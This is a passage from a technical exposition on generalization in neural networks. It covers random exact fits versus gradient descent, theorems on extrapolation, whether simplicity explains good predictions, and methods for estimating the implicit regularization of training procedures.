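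In one of their settings, each class is a Gaussian cloud. With centers two standard deviations apart and 150 examples in 3,000 dimensions, their formula gives a typical exact fit an error of about 48.5%, hardly better than chance. The first step of gradient descent from zero points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. This direction almost always fits all 150 examples and has an error of about 41.4%. The best possible classifier has an error of 15.9%.

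In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent beat the typical exact fit at every ratio of examples to dimensions they tried, up to one. The advantage disappears with enough data or sufficiently separated classes. Theisen and colleagues (2021) claimed that good classifiers are abundant in this setting, but Chen and El Alaoui point out that that analysis implicitly requires the class centers to move apart as the dimension grows.

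### Beyond the training distribution

Most of these results concern new inputs from the training distribution. In the volume argument, a parameter setting is bad only if it makes errors on that distribution, so nearly all exact fits could be accurate on it and still disagree with each other on other inputs. Two other theorems address parts of the input space that the training data don't cover.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed guess and check for factorized matrices in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* The training data are weighted sums of the entries of an unknown low-rank matrix, and the test uses only measurements perpendicular to the training ones. They proved that as the factors get wider, the random fits become no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The entries of a very wide random product are nearly independent, so fitting some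 of them gives almost no information about the others. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, rank one requires the last entry to be 6, but a very wide random factorization leaves that entry centered on zero.

Gradient descent from a small initialization can recover the low-rank matrix at any width, at least with two linear factors and suitable measurements. With many factors, guess and check can recover it too, because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved this many-factor result for a rank-one target, linear factors and a product rescaled to length 1. Their experiments on 5 × 5 matrices showed the same contrast between width and depth. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth, so neither result holds for every architecture.

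*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) gives conditions under which a random exact fit has zero generalization error. Suppose the student has P parameters and the settings that reproduce the teacher form a set of dimension R. Each example adds an equation that lowers the dimension of the set of wrong fits but removes no correct ones. After P − R + 1 examples, the set of wrong fits has a lower dimension than the set of correct ones, so a random exact fit is correct with probability 1.

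For instance, the model (a₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀)·x has 1,000 parameters, but the correct settings form a 999-dimensional set, so two examples are enough. For deep linear networks, the number of examples required is at most one more than the teacher's parameter count, however large the student is. For nonlinear networks, the bound grows with the student's width. If both networks have 10 inputs, one output, and two hidden layers, with 5 units per layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, the bound is 6,062 examples, while the student has about a million parameters.

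This theorem also implies perfect extrapolation under its assumptions. The training inputs must have a probability density, but they can all lie in a small part of a connected domain and the conclusion still holds on the whole domain. This is because the theorem requires analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, and two analytic functions that agree throughout a small region of the domain agree on all of it. Tanh networks are analytic but ReLU networks aren't. The theorem also requires noiseless labels, a teacher that the student can reproduce, and an exact fit. It doesn't cover recurrent networks that fit short sequences but fail on longer ones, because a longer sequence contains inputs outside the training domain.

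The need for an exact fit is a serious limitation. The ninth-degree polynomial in the section on spectral bias almost matches sin x between −π and π but is far from it at 3π. In their experiments, Yoshida and colleagues accepted any network with a training loss below 0.01, which is too loose to distinguish the polynomial from sin x. They also prove a bound for parameters close to an exact fit, but a small training loss doesn't guarantee that the parameters are that close. Their experiments confirmed that the test loss was low with more than the predicted number of examples. For the larger network, a classifier of handwritten digits, they mostly found the fits with Adam, although a gradient-free search gave similar results.

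### Whether simplicity explains good predictions

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that even if training selects the exact fit with the smallest norm, calling this fit "simple" doesn't explain why it predicts well. Classical learning theory connects prediction with the simplicity of a class of functions. If a class can fit only a limited range of label patterns, every function in it probably has similar errors on the training data and on new data, however complicated the individual functions are. A low norm is a property of one function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for such properties.

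How simple a function is also depends on how we describe it. In the earlier regression example, either the ℓ2 solution (1, 2) or the ℓ1 solution (0, 2.5) could count as the simplest fit, so we can't tell from simplicity alone which one predicts better.

Existing bounds based on norms or margins don't remove the objection, according to Sterkenburg and colleagues. These bounds use the norm to define a class and are typically too loose to be informative about exact fits. Also, if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, an exact fit has zero training error but at least 10% error on new data, so no bound on the difference can fall below 10%. Other bounds do give useful numbers for individual networks, but only if the network has a short description under a code chosen in advance, and whether it does depends on the data.

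We need an assumption about the target, and it is best to state it openly. The volume argument does this in terms of the probability p that random parameters compute the target, without referring to simplicity. A random exact fit to n training examples then has error of at most about log(1/p)/n. This also helps explain why one architecture can succeed on real labels and fail on random ones. Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that networks could fit random labels almost perfectly but couldn't predict new ones. For such labels, p is extremely small, so the bound is too large to guarantee accurate predictions.

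Classical theory needs a similar assumption to guarantee a low error on new data, because a class may contain no good function. The reply therefore narrows the difference between the two theories, but it doesn't explain why real targets should have a large p. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including a proposal by Batterman and Woodward (2025) that real images have statistical regularities that deep networks can exploit.

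For extrapolation, the assumption must also cover the unseen region. In the two-bit example, the preference for copying x₁ gives the right answer on the withheld input if the true rule is x₁, and the wrong answer if it is "x₁ = 1 or x₂ = −1". The training data are the same in both cases. Classical guarantees don't apply here either, because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

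### Estimating the implicit penalty

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure a training procedure's bias from gradients. They assume that the final parameters minimize the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ).

The researcher chooses a form for R, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², and finds the λ that makes the two sides match best.

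Take the training input (1, 2) with label 5 and the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². With an explicit penalty of λ = 1, the best weights are (5/6, 5/3). The negative loss gradient there is also (5/6, 5/3), so the method correctly gives λ = 1. Gradient flow from zero passes through the same point without any penalty. If training stops there, the method again gives λ = 1, which in this case describes the effect of stopping early.

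If training continues to the exact fit (1, 2), the loss gradient is zero and so is the estimate, even though gradient flow has selected the minimum-norm solution. A second version of the method compares each update with the loss gradient, but this shows no difference for plain gradient descent, which follows that gradient exactly. The method therefore detects departures from minimizing the loss, but not the preference among exact fits that the minimum-norm theorem describes.

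Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on deep ReLU networks with known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. It recovered penalties of intermediate strength accurately but had trouble with very weak and very strong ones. They then turned to early stopping in linear regression, where theory gives the exact penalty. For a direction in which the inputs have a mean square of s, the penalty after t steps of size η is

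s/[(1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1].

With curvature s = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1, the penalty equivalent to early stopping falls from 0.54 after 10 steps to 0.005 after 50. For 10 weights, the full penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries, but one trained model gives only 10 equations. Combining models trained on different datasets recovered the matrix. A simpler penalty estimated from one model differed from the one the theory predicts, yet retraining with it gave the same weights as early stopping, so reproducing the weights doesn't show that the estimated penalty is the true one.

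Gradient descent with a finite step size η is known to follow a path close to gradient flow on the loss plus (η/4)‖∇L‖². Rudoler and colleagues also recovered this effect with the method, by comparing the updates with the path of gradient flow on the loss alone.

No exact formula was available for dropout in networks trained on handwritten digits, so a simple ℓ2 penalty was tried. It explained only a small part of the loss gradient, and networks retrained with the estimated penalty instead of dropout didn't match the test performance of the originals.
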